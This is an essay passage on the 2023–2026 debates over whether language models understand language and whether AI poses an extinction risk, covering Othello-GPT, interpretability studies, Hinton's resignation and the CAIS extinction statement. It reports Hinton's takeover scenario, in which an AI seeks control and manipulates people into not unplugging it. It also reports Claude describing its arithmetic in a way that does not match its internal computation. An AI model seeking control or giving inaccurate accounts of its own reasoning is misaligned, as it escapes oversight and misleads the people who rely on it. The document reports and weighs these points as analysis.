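A much smaller system gives better evidence, because its makers knew exactly what was in its training data. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) asked whether a language model only memorises "surface statistics" or also represents whatever produced the sequences it learns from. They cited Bender and Koller among those who thought this kind of training was inherently limiting.

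They used Othello, a game in which two players put black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. One therefore has to know the colours of the discs already on the board to tell whether a move is legal.

The researchers trained a small GPT-style model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received each game as a list of squares, with one "word" for each of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc. Nobody told it the rules or that there was a board. After training, its top choice for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. A version trained on a much smaller set of championship games chose an illegal move 5.17% of the time.

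Memorised games could not explain this. The researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another version without any games that start with it, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still 0.02%.

They then looked for a representation of the board inside the model. They used probes, which are small separate programs meant to read a fact from the numbers a model computes along the way, called activations. In this case the fact was whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, the simplest kind, never had an error rate below 20%. Slightly more powerful nonlinear probes got it down to 1.7%. On an untrained model, nonlinear probes were wrong about 26% of the time, so the probe alone could not account for the 1.7% result.

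Still, a model might contain information that it never uses. To check this, the researchers changed the activations in small steps while the model was running. Each step followed the rule x′ = x − α · ∂L/∂x, where x is the activations, α is the step size, and L measures how far the probe's reading is from the board the researchers want. They repeated this until the probe's reading matched a board with one square changed, and then looked at which moves the model predicted.

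The predictions matched the altered board. Over 1,000 test positions, the model averaged 0.12 errors in its list of legal moves, compared with 2.68 when the researchers left the activations alone. They also tested 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, so none were in the training data. Changing the activations there reduced the average from 2.59 errors to 0.06.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found why the linear probes had failed. Othello-GPT represents discs as "mine" and "yours" rather than black and white, and these labels swap after every move. Training linear probes to detect "mine" and "yours" raised accuracy from about 75% to as much as 99.6%. The researchers could also flip a disc by adding a single vector to the activations at each layer, leaving only 0.10 errors on average.

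Bender and her co-authors wrote in their 2021 paper that a language model's text is not grounded in "any model of the world", and could not be, because of what the training data leaves out. But Othello-GPT was trained only on sequences of symbols, and it still built a model of the board. The kind of training alone therefore does not show that a system has no model of anything beyond the symbols.

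It is unclear how far this carries over to ordinary language, because a list of Othello moves fixes the position of every disc, while text describes the world partially and often wrongly. Nanda and his co-authors also found that from about move 30, the model often computed the legal moves before it had computed the state of the board. They suspected that it was using simpler rules, which could work late in the game because fewer squares are empty.

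Later researchers disagreed about how to interpret this. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) treats training on Othello games as further support for the idea that language models learn the rules of a system instead of merely memorising patterns. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Melanie Mitchell described the Othello studies as perhaps the most widely cited evidence for world models, but concluded that strong evidence for abstract world models in large language models was still missing. She wrote that the abilities of the narrow systems in those studies might come from large "bags of heuristics", many separate rules of thumb with no unified model behind them.

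Even a bag of heuristics is more than a store of remembered sequences, since it has to work on positions the model has never encountered. Mitchell questions how humanlike and general the internal model is.

### What the sceptics replied

OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's training data, so outsiders could not tell whether the model had solved a problem or had seen the answer in training. In March 2023 the engineer Horace He tested it on easy problems from a programming contest site. It solved all ten from before its training data ended in 2021 and none of ten recent ones. The Microsoft researchers had invented new tasks to try to avoid testing memorized answers, but they did not know the full training data either. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) lists secrecy among the field's continuing problems, along with the difficulty of reproducing results.

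Other critics took problems that a model could solve and changed them slightly. The psychologist Tomer Ullman did this in February 2023, after reports that an earlier OpenAI model could work out what people in a story believe. In the original test, someone finds a closed bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", and the model correctly predicts that she will expect chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, the model still predicted that she would expect chocolate.

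Mitchell and Krakauer argued more generally that models of this size can pick up correlations no person would notice, so a test that measures understanding in people may measure something else in a machine. They also raised the possibility that such systems work entirely by correlation and will still come to do everything that understanding does for people. They asked whether it would then make sense to keep calling the method a "shortcut".

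Their review draws on a 2022 survey, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, that shows how divided researchers were. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues asked specialists in language technology whether they agreed that some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Of the 480 who answered, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed.

The survey ran in May and June 2022, before ChatGPT, and the question was about what is possible in principle, so it does not show what people thought of GPT-4. But about half the specialists rejected something very close to Bender and Koller's main conclusion, which means neither side could honestly claim to speak for the field in 2023.

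Opinions about whether language models understand language did not always match opinions about extinction, either. Yann LeCun of Meta, who later became one of the best-known opponents of the extinction warnings, co-wrote a 2022 article claiming that a system trained on language alone would never come close to human intelligence, even if it were trained until "the heat death of the universe". Gary Marcus had spent years collecting language models' mistakes as evidence that they do not understand, but he signed the pause letter. He saw the wide use of unreliable systems as a reason in itself to slow down.

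### Tracing a larger model

For two years, the best evidence from examining a model's internal workings concerned a board game. In March 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which examined the company's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built an approximation of the model that was easier to understand, using "features", patterns of activity that often match a recognisable concept, and traced how one feature affects the next. They then strengthened or suppressed features in the original model to see whether its output changed as they had predicted from the tracing.

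In an experiment on rhyme, the researchers gave the model a line about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it, and let it write the next line. Features for the word "rabbit" became active before the model had written any of the second line, which ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed those features, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they inserted the idea of "green", it wrote a different line that ended in "green". Although the model produces one word at a time, it had chosen the last word first and written towards it.

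The researchers also looked at how the model adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimates roughly how large the answer is, another determines that the last digit is 5, and together they give 95. Nobody had programmed this method. When they asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one.

This evidence partly supports each side. The model really does calculate the sum and does not appear to be recalling a memorized answer. However, its explanation is close to what the 2021 paper would lead one to expect, because it is fluent and based on human text but does not match what happened inside the model.

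Caution is warranted because Anthropic sells the model it was studying, and its researchers said that their method gave a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even so, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) presents findings from this kind of research as a challenge to the view that language models approximate a "Blockhead", the philosopher Ned Block's name for an imaginary machine that seems intelligent because it looks up every reply in a gigantic table. The experiments with Othello and rhyme make that comparison very hard to defend.

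### Failures and proofs, 2025 and 2026

Models that plan a rhyme can still make mistakes that no competent person would make. In *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, Marcus gives the example of an illegal chess move that slides an opponent's pawn sideways across several squares. He argues that language models cannot build and maintain adequate models of the world, even one as small as a chessboard. The Othello researchers found nearly the opposite, though they studied a system trained only on that game.

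Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, ran an experiment that is easier to compare with Othello-GPT. They trained a model on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted them well. When they adapted it to predict the forces behind the motion, its predictions implied a physically meaningless formula instead of Newton's law of gravity. The weak point in Hinton's argument is that a system can evidently predict very well using something cruder than the simplest true explanation.

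A more famous result from the same year is less convincing. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., 2025), by researchers at Apple, tested models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. It reported that the models solved small versions of puzzles like the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs, but failed completely once there were enough discs, even when given the procedure. Critics pointed out that the full list of moves for the larger puzzles was too long for the models to write, and that some of the study's river-crossing puzzles had no solution.

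However, AI models have since become much better at mathematics. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems from the institute Epoch AI. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that the best model solved about 5% of them when the set was released in July 2025, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. Astra then solved the one problem that no AI system had solved before.

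The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch corrected the set between the two tests and reduced it from 50 problems to 43, but that change could hardly account for a jump of this size. OpenAI also commissioned much of FrontierMath and has had access to many of its problems, which again raises the concern that the model may have been trained on them.

New theorems would avoid the problem of leaked answers, since a model cannot copy a proof that does not exist yet. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A successful check rules out gaps in the argument, but mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the paper's claim and that the result is new and worthwhile. OpenAI acknowledged that the results without Lean proofs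 could contain errors, according to *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, October 2026). People will have to check those results themselves, which will take a long time.

If even a modest share of the manuscripts survive scrutiny, it will be hard to describe the model that produced them as haphazardly stitching text together. One can still say it recombines known techniques, as mathematicians also do.

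Mathematics may make these systems look more capable than they are, because its problems are clearly stated and a proof is either right or wrong. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. Two cases are a small sample, but they fit the older pattern of great skill on some tasks and poor judgement on others that seem no harder.

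### Bender's position in 2026, and what is left of the three claims

Bender has not changed her mind. In her encyclopedia article, published in June 2026, she calls AI "a parlor trick". She grants that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are more complex than ELIZA, but writes that at a fundamental level they too are "only manipulating linguistic form". She suggests that people who say such a system reasons may be mistaking a program that repeatedly outputs likely next words for one that does what they would do.

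Companies infer general abilities from scores on a limited number of tests. Bender also reasonably argues that these inferences are unsupported without a theory of how the system gets its results. Researchers have tried to supply small parts of such a theory through work like the Othello and rhyme experiments, but her article does not discuss this work. It also predates the mathematics results of that autumn.

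Later evidence counts most heavily against the claim that language models mostly recombine their training text. The claim was a reasonable reading of the evidence on BERT, and it still fits some model behavior, such as Claude's explanation of how it adds numbers. But it is wrong as a general description. Othello-GPT handled board positions that cannot occur in a legal game, and Claude 3.5 Haiku chose a rhyme before writing the line.

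The claim that readers supply meaning has held up well as a description of people, who imagine a mind behind a chatbot as readily as they did with ELIZA in 1966. But readers also supply meaning when a person wrote the text, so the claim was never much evidence about the machine.

More evidence may not settle the remaining claim, that form alone cannot give meaning, because no test score can tell us which definition of meaning to use. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) observes that even Mitchell and Krakauer's review does not define understanding or say how to test for it. A critic who thinks meaning requires a link to what a speaker intends to communicate can accept every correct answer and valid proof and still say that the system only manipulates form. But if meaning is the role that a word plays among other concepts, language models already have some of it.

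## May 2023: Hinton leaves Google and is criticised

Hinton, who believed that language models understand what they read, resigned from Google in the spring of 2023. The New York Times broke the news on 1 May, and within days he had repeated his warnings about AI to CNN, MIT Technology Review and Reuters. He was 75 and had worked at the company for about a decade, part-time according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*. In 1986 he had co-written a famous paper on backpropagation, the procedure that adjusts a neural network's connections after each error. His warning that a technology he had helped invent might end humanity made a simpler story than an open letter with thousands of signatures.

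Hinton gave several reasons for leaving. At a conference on 3 May, he said it was time to retire because his memory was getting worse and he forgot things when he programmed. He had also changed his mind about how computers compare with the brain. And he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", according to a tweet of his quoted in DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023).

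### What changed his mind

Hinton had long assumed that the brain learned better than any computer model, and he thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. In a 2021 speech reported by WHDH, he said autonomous weapons frightened him much more than robots taking over, which he called "a very long way off". By May 2023 he was predicting machines smarter than people in 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence", and said he might be totally wrong.

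Hinton had been alarmed by GPT-4's performance and by how the largest models compared with the brain. He estimated that these models had about a trillion connections and a brain has about 100 trillion, yet the models seemed to know perhaps a thousand times as much as any one person. He concluded that backpropagation might be a much better way of learning than whatever the brain does.

Hinton's other comparison was between how models and people share what they learn. If 10,000 copies of a model each study different data, they can average the changes to their connections, and every copy then has what all the others learned. Someone who understands quantum mechanics has to teach it to other people slowly.

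The argument from copying is the better one, because it follows from how digital computers work and does not depend on whether the models understand anything. The number of connections shows at most that models store facts compactly. Models also need far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so people learn more efficiently in that respect. Hinton himself thought GPT-4 reasoned only about as well as a person with an IQ of 80 or 90.

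Hinton also warned that week of dangers that did not require machines smarter than people: lost jobs, robot soldiers, "bad actors" and a public that could no longer tell what was true.

*Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, by Brown, summarises the argument about a takeover that Hinton made at the conference. He said that evolution gave people goals they cannot easily turn off, such as staying alive, but that AI systems have only the goals people give them. He expected that someone would sooner or later let these systems set their own subgoals. Since more control helps with almost any goal, he thought a system would soon start seeking it. The system would not need a body, because it could learn from novels and from Machiavelli how to manipulate people into acting for it. He compared the victims to a two-year-old who is asked to choose between peas and cauliflower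 and does not realise that she could refuse both.

Hinton supported this with analogies rather than experiments. He told CNN that less intelligent things hardly ever control more intelligent ones. That is true of animals, but nobody designed them or chose what they wanted. The analogy is a reason to take the risk seriously, but we cannot use it to estimate how likely a takeover is.

### His view of Google and of the pause letter

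Hinton tweeted that Google had "acted very responsibly" and did not accuse it of anything. He told the conference that competition between companies and between countries made AI development inevitable. According to an article for the engineering institution IET, his departure was not a "re-run" of what had happened with Gebru and Mitchell.

He also rejected the pause. *Why the ‘Godfather of AI’ decided he had to ‘blow the whistle’*, Korn's written report of the CNN interview, quotes him as saying that he had not signed the letter because "if people in America stop, people in China wouldn't". He called a pause "utterly unrealistic" in Reuters' *AI pioneer says its threat to world may be 'more urgent' than climate change* (2023).

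It is less clear whether he would have wanted a pause if one had been possible. On 3 May he said that it might be quite sensible to stop developing these systems, but naive to think anyone would. Two days later he wrote in a tweet, quoted in *The 'godfather of A.I.' says his technology is a bigger threat than climate change* (Daniel, 2023), that AI had "so much possible benefit" that development should continue, with comparable resources going into safety. He hoped that China and the United States might still agree on preventing an AI takeover, as they might on avoiding nuclear war, because everyone would lose from either. But he had also objected that a pause would be very hard to verify, a problem that would affect most agreements of this kind.

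Hinton told Reuters that technology leaders "have the best understanding of it", though politicians had to be involved too. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", had argued almost the opposite a month earlier, when they called for the people AI affects most to have a say.

### The question about Gebru

On 2 May, CNN's Jake Tapper mentioned earlier whistleblowers and said Google had forced out one of them, Timnit Gebru, "for voicing his concerns". Hinton corrected him: "Timnit's actually a woman." Tapper also asked whether Hinton wished he had supported the whistleblowers more.

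Hinton replied that "they were rather different concerns from mine" and that it is easier to voice concerns "if you leave the company first". He then said their concerns "aren't as existentially serious" as the idea of machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over. Korn's report did not include this exchange, but it soon became the best-known part of the interview among AI ethics researchers.

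Hinton described discrimination as a different and less serious danger, though he did not say it was unimportant. But Tapper had asked him about loyalty to colleagues, and Hinton's comparison did not answer that question.

Hinton's concerns also overlapped with those of Gebru and her co-authors more than he suggested. They had warned that fluent machine-written text would deceive people, and Hinton now worried about that as well. But a Twitter user quoted by Thalen, in *Google’s ex-AI chief praised for speaking out*, overstated the overlap by calling his concerns "the very same" as the ones Google had silenced, since their paper does not discuss machines taking control.

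### His silence while he worked at Google

Margaret Mitchell told the Associated Press she was upset that Hinton had not spoken out during his decade in a position of power at Google, especially after Gebru's removal. Meredith Whittaker, by then president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, was harsher. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, she described his interviews as an "autumn-years redemption tour". She said she had not seen him at any of the protests against Google's drone contract, or heard him object when the company hired a union-busting firm. She argued that staying quiet while a company punishes critics means "tacitly endorsing" the punishment.

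Whittaker did not know Hinton well, and he may have spoken up in private without her hearing of it. But he did not claim to have done so when Tapper asked him, and he did not respond to Fast Company's request for comment. About a week after Gebru lost her job, Fortune (2020) reported that more than 2,200 Google employees had publicly protested her treatment by signing a letter. Most of them presumably had more to fear from their managers than Hinton, a Turing Award winner, did.

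Part of Hinton's defence is convincing. "Until very recently, I thought this existential crisis was a long way off," he says in the Associated Press article *Scientists warn of AI dangers but don't agree on solutions*, and his 2021 speech supports this. So nobody can fairly blame him for keeping quiet about extinction. But someone who considers language models harmless can still object when a company orders a researcher to withdraw a paper about them.

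Hinton said that it is easier to speak after leaving, and Gebru's case shows that he was right. Whittaker replied that "if personal ease is your metric, then you're not wrong", but that employees have more power together because they can refuse to do the work.

The criticism of his silence therefore seems mostly justified, but it concerns how he behaved as a colleague and gives no reason to think his warning was false.

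Yoshua Bengio became more worried in the same months and told the Associated Press that he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton, but the complaint about silence is harder to apply to him. He had talked for years about biased data, automated weapons and lost jobs. He was also the only one of the three 2018 Turing Award winners who had not taken a job at a technology giant, so he had no Google colleagues to defend.

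Fortune (2021) reported that Samy Bengio, a research manager at Google, quit in April 2021 and that his farewell email did not mention Gebru, Mitchell or the disagreements behind their departures. His case looks like a closer parallel to Hinton's, although the email is poor evidence of what he had done for them before. Google had also cut his responsibilities after the dispute, whereas Hinton left on good terms.

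### What counts as existential

Whittaker told Fast Company that it was "stunning" to deny that AI's present harms are existential when Black people, women, disabled people and people in insecure jobs suffer most from them. She took Hinton's remark as the view of a rich man with investments in AI companies who would never suffer such harms himself.

Hinton and Whittaker were using the word "existential" differently. People who warn of extinction call a risk existential if it threatens humanity as a whole. In that sense Hinton's comparison is almost true by definition, because a biased hiring program will not cause human extinction. Whittaker meant a threat to the existence of particular people. A wrongful arrest or a refused benefit can ruin someone's life, and the safety of others is little comfort to that person.

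How much attention a possible disaster deserves depends on its size, how likely it is, and whether anyone can do something about it now. Hinton was unsure how likely extinction was and admitted that he had no solution. The harms that Mitchell and Whittaker described were certain, and people had proposed remedies for some of them. Hinton could still have been right to rank extinction above these harms, since even a small chance of everyone dying could outweigh them, but he had not shown that he was.

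Whittaker's case against the danger itself was weaker. She said there was no evidence that large models had "the spark of consciousness", and that people could still unplug the servers. Hinton's argument depends on a system pursuing goals effectively, whether or not it is conscious. He also expected a much smarter system to talk people out of unplugging it. A better objection would have been that nobody had shown such a system was close.

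The financial motive she suspected explains little about Hinton's position. He had invested in Cohere, an AI company, and told the Associated Press that he would keep the investment because language models were useful in medicine and elsewhere. But Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, thought that talk of extinction harmed practical policy work, so Hinton was hardly repeating the company's position.

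Mitchell called it "a privilege" that Hinton could skip over discrimination, hate speech and non-consensual pornography of women "to worry about something farther off". Hinton did talk about the nearer problems of jobs and false information, but he said little that week about the harms Mitchell listed, which AI ethics researchers had spent years documenting.

### Whom the press believed

In a tweet quoted by Thalen, Whittaker accepted that AI poses risks but said she was "ceaselessly annoyed by the pattern". She wrote that women, including Gebru, Mitchell and herself, had raised the alarm years earlier and that their employers had retaliated. She told Fast Company that people treated Hinton's word as final: "finally we're hearing it from the father, so it must be true."

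Some of that week's events fit her description. Tapper thought Gebru was a man. By 4 May, Musk and the White House had both sought Hinton's advice, according to *‘Godfather of A.I.’ says Elon Musk and the White House have asked ...* (Royle, 2023). Gebru faced an online harassment campaign after her own departure from Google.

But major outlets had covered Timnit Gebru's removal from Google in 2020 closely enough that the company's chief executive promised an investigation. Some reports on Hinton's resignation in 2023, including those by VentureBeat and Startup Daily, also recalled her case.

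It is hard to separate the effect of sex and race on the coverage from the effect of other differences. Hinton had a Turing Award and was turning against his life's work. His claim was also more dramatic, and he made it when millions of people were using ChatGPT. A fair test would compare him with a woman of similar standing who had issued the same warning at the same time. Whittaker may well be right that prejudice played a part, but the coverage of one resignation cannot show how large a part.

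### Whether Hinton was a whistleblower

Hinton told CNN that he wanted to "sort of blow the whistle". Mohammad Hosseini, a researcher at Northwestern University, objected in West Hawaii Today that this "looks nothing like whistle-blowing", and that a real whistleblower would reveal what was happening inside Google. He contrasted Hinton with Gebru, whose concerns he found "unambiguous and specific".

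Hosseini is right that Hinton was not a whistle-blower, since he disclosed nothing secret and praised his former employer. But by that standard "Stochastic Parrots" was not whistle-blowing either, because it surveyed published research. The public learned about Google's inner workings from the fight over the paper. Hinton did not need secrets to make his case, which relied on GPT-4, a competitor's product that anyone could pay to use, and on general facts about computers and brains.

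Hosseini's comparison of their advice is harder to answer. Gebru and her co-authors had told developers to weigh environmental impact and financial cost first, document their data, and explore alternatives to ever larger models. A company could start doing all of that immediately. Hinton advised putting many more people and much more money into a problem he was not sure anyone could solve. His advice gave lawmakers much less to act on, though it may be all an honest person can say about a new danger.

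### What he said afterwards

In late June, at a technology conference in Toronto, Hinton listed six risks of AI. *Six Areas of Concern from the 'Godfather of AI'* (Hall, 2023) lists bias and discrimination first, followed by military robots, unemployment, online echo chambers, fake news and the risk to humanity's existence. Hinton thought bias was "relatively easy to fix compared with all the other things". He said developers should aim for a system that is significantly less biased than what it replaces, rather than one that is completely unbiased.

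That is a sensible target, since a useful system shouldn't be rejected for being imperfect. It is more doubtful that the target is "easy" to meet, because someone has to measure the bias of both the old system and the new one, and then the company has to act on the result. Google had dismissed both leaders of the team it employed to look for such problems.

In August, Hinton told Rolling Stone that bias and discrimination were already happening and needed urgent attention, but that machines replacing humans as the most intelligent beings would be the more serious threat. He had ranked the two the same way on CNN, though less clearly and considerately. His comments still left unanswered Tapper's question of whether he should have supported Gebru.

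Neither of them seems to have returned to the exchange in public since, even after Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. In May 2023 he had told the Associated Press that he didn't "really have any regrets", because he had thought the danger was far off. But in December 2024, Deschamps (2024) reported in *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner* that Hinton wished he had thought about safety earlier.

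He also became much more willing to criticise companies. After the Nobel announcement he said that Sam Altman had turned out to be "much less concerned with safety than with profits" (Fortune, 2024), and in his acceptance speech he attacked the pursuit of "short-term profits" (BetaKit, *Geoffrey Hinton decries tech companies chasing “short-term profits” in Nobel Prize acceptance speech*). By autumn 2026, he was accusing Altman, Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg of understanding the risks and choosing money anyway, in a Guardian interview (covered in Mediafax, *Afirmația surprinzătoare a unuia dintre „nașii AI”*). Whittaker had told Fast Company in 2023 that the people to worry about were those running the corporations.

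## 30 May 2023: the extinction statement and its rejection

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation that Hendrycks directs, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023, four weeks after Hinton's resignation became news. It reads: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Roose (2023) reported more than 350 signatories in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*.

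Hendrycks told Roose that the Center had kept the text to 22 words so that people who disagreed about particular dangers or remedies could still sign. He thought a long list of policies would have diluted the message. In a short preamble, the Center wrote that experts found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many shared them. Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for some industry leaders.

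Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, shared the statement and wrote that his government was looking at it very carefully. The wider public seems to have missed or forgotten it. In September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic among people who had just discovered that leading AI researchers discuss odds of catastrophe of 10%, 20% or more. A resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had set it off. Yet a poll that the Center cited in 2023 had already found that 61% of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future. People in 2026 were probably shocked to learn that AI's builders thought so too, which the statement was meant to make known.

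The pause letter had called on laboratories to stop particular work immediately. The extinction statement makes a graver claim, using the word "extinction", which the letter had avoided, but it asks for much less. It sets no deadline, proposes no policy and does not specify who should do the mitigating. This helps explain why so many people who had not signed the letter signed the statement. Hinton had called a pause unrealistic, and Altman had complained that the letter lacked technical nuance, though Fortune pointed out that the 22-word statement has hardly any more. An executive could sign it without changing any plans, so a signature is poor evidence of what someone was willing to do, though it is decent evidence of what they were willing to say in public.

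### Who signed

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the best-known signatories first. The heads of three leading laboratories signed: Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. So did three Turing Award winners, Hinton, Bengio and the cryptographer Martin Hellman, as well as Russell and his textbook co-author, Peter Norvig. No leaders from Meta signed, though two of its employees appear on a later copy of the list.

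The philosophers who signed included David Chalmers, Daniel Dennett and Peter Singer, as well as Toby Ord and William MacAskill, who are known for their work on longtermism. The climate campaigner Bill McKibben, the musician Grimes, Bill Gates and a former president of Estonia also signed.

Some signatories worked on problems closer to those of AI ethics researchers. Marian Rogers Croak was a vice-president at Google's centre for responsible AI. Shiri Dori-Hacohen also signed, although she had objected in March when the Future of Life Institute cited her work in the pause letter. She had argued that AI could worsen the risk of nuclear war or climate disaster without reaching human-level intelligence. The extinction statement does not mention human-level intelligence, so signing it did not contradict her objection.

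The Center confirmed signatures by email or personal contact and so avoided the false names that had embarrassed the Future of Life Institute. It published only the names of people it considered notable, so the list does not show what share of AI researchers agreed.

### What the signatories meant

The statement contains no argument and no account of how AI might kill everyone. Any power it has to persuade comes from who signed it, so what the signatories meant is important.

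Bruce Schneier, a well-known computer security expert, partly withdrew his endorsement within two days. He wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had read the statement as a comparison and thought AI belonged in the same category as pandemics and nuclear weapons. He called spending as much effort on AI as on future pandemics "a really low bar". He admitted that he should have paid attention to the word "extinction" and concluded that he should stop signing group statements, but his name remained on the list.

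Yudkowsky, by contrast, was satisfied with the statement, though it was much milder than the pause letter, which he had refused to sign because it was too mild. In Fast Company's *What is the real point of all these letters warning about AI*, he explains that the statement sounds true whether one thinks the problem is more or less under control or expects AI to kill everyone by default. He calls it "a tent large enough to include me".

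The brevity worked as Hendrycks intended, but it also let someone who denied that AI could cause extinction sign the same sentence as someone who thought it would do so by default. We can't tell how many signatories were like Schneier, since the Center did not ask anyone for a probability or a date. The list shows that several hundred prominent people thought AI could do damage on the scale of a pandemic, but it is weaker evidence for the claim most newspapers took from it.

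### Rogue people before rogue machines

The most careful rejection came within two days, in an essay by Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI teaching group fast.ai, and Narayanan. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) denied that preventing human extinction from AI was a global priority, a term they reserved for problems that are both the most important and the most urgent. They did not deny that an AI system might one day wipe out humanity, and they allowed that the advances of 2023 had perhaps made this more likely. A technologist on sabbatical to study extinction risk posted a point-by-point reply on 1 June.

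The essay first addresses the statement's phrase "from AI", which it takes to imply a machine acting by itself. It argues that a "rogue human" using AI would probably do the same harm much earlier. For example, before anyone builds a system that could both design a deadly virus and decide to release it, someone will probably have built one that can design the virus for a person who asks.

This order of events is plausible, because a tool needs fewer abilities than a machine that plans and acts alone, but it is an odd reason to give extinction a lower priority. If a malicious person with AI could kill everyone sooner than a rogue machine could, extinction is closer than the signatories feared. The statement seems to cover that case too, since Hendrycks listed malicious use among the immediate risks of AI in the press release.

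The argument also leaves out motive. Hardly anyone wants to kill everyone, and a criminal who wants money or a government that wants power has good reason to stop far short of it. People who fear a loss of control worry about a system with a goal no human would share. Such a system could be the first to attempt something people had long been able to do but had not wanted to.

Later events could test this premise at a smaller scale by showing whether people using AI caused serious harm before AI systems did so against their operators' wishes.

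### Who gains from the rules

Lazar and colleagues then argued that the greatest risks of technology have come from the people who control it and use it to gather wealth and power. They wrote that the executives who had signed the statement were in the best position to do this, and that the rules these executives proposed would strengthen them further. They called the executives "Prometheans" who want to profit from bringing people fire and also be trusted as the firefighters.

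Altman had given the critics material for their argument. He had told a Senate subcommittee that he supported government licences for companies that build the most capable models, and a week before the statement he and two colleagues proposed an international agency for AI modelled on the one for nuclear energy. Yet he had threatened to withdraw OpenAI's services from the European Union if it "overregulated" AI, according to Fast Company. A large company can afford a licence more easily than a small competitor can, but a government could also refuse to give it one.

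In his point-by-point answer, the technologist said that Hinton, Bengio and Russell had little to gain and that Hinton had given up a lucrative job. He added that Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, had written about the danger in his doctoral thesis, long before he had a company to protect. These are good reasons to think that many signatories were sincere, but they do not answer the essay's main point, which concerns the effects of the rules. Licensing could entrench OpenAI even if Altman sincerely feared extinction.

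Still, the objection applies to Altman's proposals rather than to the statement, which does not mention licences. Most of the professors who signed it had not asked for any. Whether licensing rules would favour the companies that wanted them could become clear once governments had written some. Critics also suspected that the warnings were a form of advertising.

### The shutdown dilemma

Lazar and colleagues then asked whether extinction from AI was as pressing as the other dangers the statement named. In May 2023 people were still dying of COVID-19, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat. They wrote that climate change, which the statement leaves out, had very likely already begun to be catastrophic.

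They argued that if the signatories thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything over to national governments, and the researchers should call for these systems to be eliminated instead of trying to make them safe. Since hardly any were doing this, they concluded that most signatories must think the danger was "a way off yet" and would require a significant scientific advance that nobody could foresee.

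The technologist answered that no company could solve the problem by stopping alone, because a less careful competitor would take the lead and put the world in more danger. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. He suggested international agreement, as with nuclear weapons.

That is a fair reply for any single laboratory, but less so for three leading laboratories whose heads had just signed the same document. The heads could have added that each laboratory would stop if the others did, or that they would accept a binding limit on all of them. Meta and others might have carried on, so such a promise would not have removed the danger, but it would have made the statement much harder to dismiss.

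One signatory, Yudkowsky, had already accepted the essay's demand in March, when he called for governments to shut down the large computing clusters. The dilemma therefore had some merit, since people who hold his view tend to say so, and most of the other signatories were not saying so.

But the two options leave out many other views. Someone might put the chance of disaster from the next few models at one in a thousand and the chance over 15 years at one in ten. That person thinks the danger is not imminent, but that ordinary progress might be enough to bring it about without an unforeseeable discovery. Hinton's tentative forecast of 5 to 20 years put him close to this position. Schneier did agree with the essay that runaway AI was far off, but nobody had polled the other signatories.

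The claim about a scientific advance was the essay's boldest prediction, and in principle the easiest to check. It would be wrong if developers produced dangerously capable systems by continuing to enlarge and refine the methods behind GPT-4, and right if progress stalled until somebody had a new idea. But the essay did not specify what would count as a significant advance, so any outcome between these two would be open to dispute.

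### Importance and urgency

Lazar and colleagues considered the danger distant and concluded that serious risks closer at hand should come first. They wrote that AI systems were already causing "more concentrated harm", and would increase inequality and help power-hungry governments and unscrupulous companies limit people's freedom. They argued that much of this could be reduced without a scientific breakthrough. They also asked why anyone should trust us to deal with future systems if we will not do the hard work of dealing with present ones.

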